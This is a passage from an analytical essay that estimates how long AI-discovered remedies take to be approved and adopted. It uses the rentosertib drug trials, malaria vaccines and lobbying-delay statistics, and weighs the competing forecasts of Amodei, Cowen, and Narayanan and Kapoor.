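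The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems that diagnose illness as well as doctors do in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospitals. Programmers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. The longer wait in medicine comes largely from testing and preparation, which patients may well want.

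### Waiting for evidence

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how long a remedy can take even without much political opposition. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, which took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. The company then had to test the drug in animals and people. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by about 20 on a placebo, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. Such a small trial can't show reliably whether the drug works or how often it causes harm.

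In September 2026, the first patient received a dose in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Most of that time will be spent finding patients, following them and analysing the results. The FDA aims to review a standard application within ten months of accepting it. If rentosertib is approved in 2030, about nine years will have passed since the AI finished its part, and disagreement over values will have caused hardly any of that delay.

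As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Most drugs that enter trials fail, and Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that sceptics think the failure rate could stay around 90 per cent. A forecaster who blamed bureaucracy for every unapproved drug would therefore greatly overestimate the effect of resistance.

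Trials also involve values, because someone has to decide how much certainty is enough, as the court did with Golden Rice. Approving the COVID-19 vaccines in two months, as Amodei would have preferred, would have meant accepting less evidence of safety in return for earlier protection.

Mathematics is at the other extreme. In 2026, AI proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematicians could check the proofs, often with a computer, and begin to use them without anyone having to run a trial, change a law or persuade local residents. The speed of those results is good evidence of how fast AI can do research, but we can infer very little from it about how fast a city would adopt a housing plan proposed by AI.

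### Putting a number on political delay

Past policy disputes give a rough estimate of the delay, though no survey or model provides a standard allowance. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed a random sample of Washington lobbying issues and found that policy changed in about 40 per cent of cases within four years. If the chance of change was the same every year, it was about 12 per cent a year (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.6). At that rate, half of disputed policies would change within about five and a half years, and 28 per cent would still be unchanged after ten.

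Those figures are roughly in line with two well-known cases. Washington State took five years to get from its first failed vote on a carbon price to a law, and California took seven to allow apartments near public transport. The estimate may be too high for countries with fewer veto players than the United States. It may be too low for the most bitter disputes, because some have almost no chance of ending in any given year and a change in policy isn't always the one reformers wanted.

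AI could raise or lower a policy's yearly chance of passing. If better forecasts and mediation raised it to 20 per cent, half of the policies would pass in about three years, and 11 per cent would still be waiting after ten. If AI produced so many proposals that legislators seldom got to any one of them, and the chance fell to 5 per cent, 60 per cent would still be waiting after ten years.

The delay to allow for disagreement therefore depends on what AI proposes. A forecaster could reasonably add none for a mathematical proof and, beyond the time needed for trials, very little for a drug that few people object to. For a disputed national policy, about five years is a sensible starting point, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of waiting more than ten. For a treaty that needs the consent of rival powers, such as one on autonomous weapons, any date would be a guess.

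### Signs that would favour each forecast

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* identifies institutional friction as one of three testable disagreements behind the range of forecasts. The most useful measurement would be how long a remedy takes to gain legal approval after it has been proven to work. Researchers would need to choose the remedies before knowing what happened to them, as Baumgartner and colleagues did with lobbying issues. They should separately record how long each approved remedy took to reach half of the people who needed it.

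If both times fell sharply, even for remedies that many people disliked, Amodei and the AI Futures Project would look right. Cowen's view would gain support if approval stayed as slow as ever while AI produced many good candidates for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if approval became quick but hospitals, firms and schools still took decades to reorganise around what had been approved.

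Researchers could isolate the delay caused by disagreement by comparing remedies that are equally hard to test but differ in how many people object to them. Two vaccines, one of them opposed by an organised campaign, might be similar enough, whereas a new malaria drug and a gene drive against mosquitoes would differ too much technically. If AI shortened the wait only for the undisputed vaccine, objections would be a more likely cause of the remaining delay for the disputed one than paperwork.

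Malaria vaccines also provide a baseline for Amodei's guess about the poorest countries. The first one had completed its main trial by 2014, but the World Health Organization did not recommend it for wide use until 2021, after pilot programmes in three African countries. Routine vaccination beyond those pilots began in 2024. If vaccines designed by AI went from a completed main trial to routine use in two or three years, half of the health benefits might well arrive on his schedule.

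Rule changes would be an earlier sign, since they would come before most of the remedies. Amodei's forecast would look more plausible if regulators began to accept simulations in place of some human trials, or if a country with faster trials attracted many companies and other countries copied it. Cowen's would look more plausible if legislatures debated such reforms for years without passing them.

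Economic growth is a less reliable guide. A rise to 10 per cent a year would be strong evidence against both Cowen and most of the economists in the survey. But growth could stay near 2 per cent even if AI did enormous good, because a drug that gave people ten more healthy years might barely raise measured growth.
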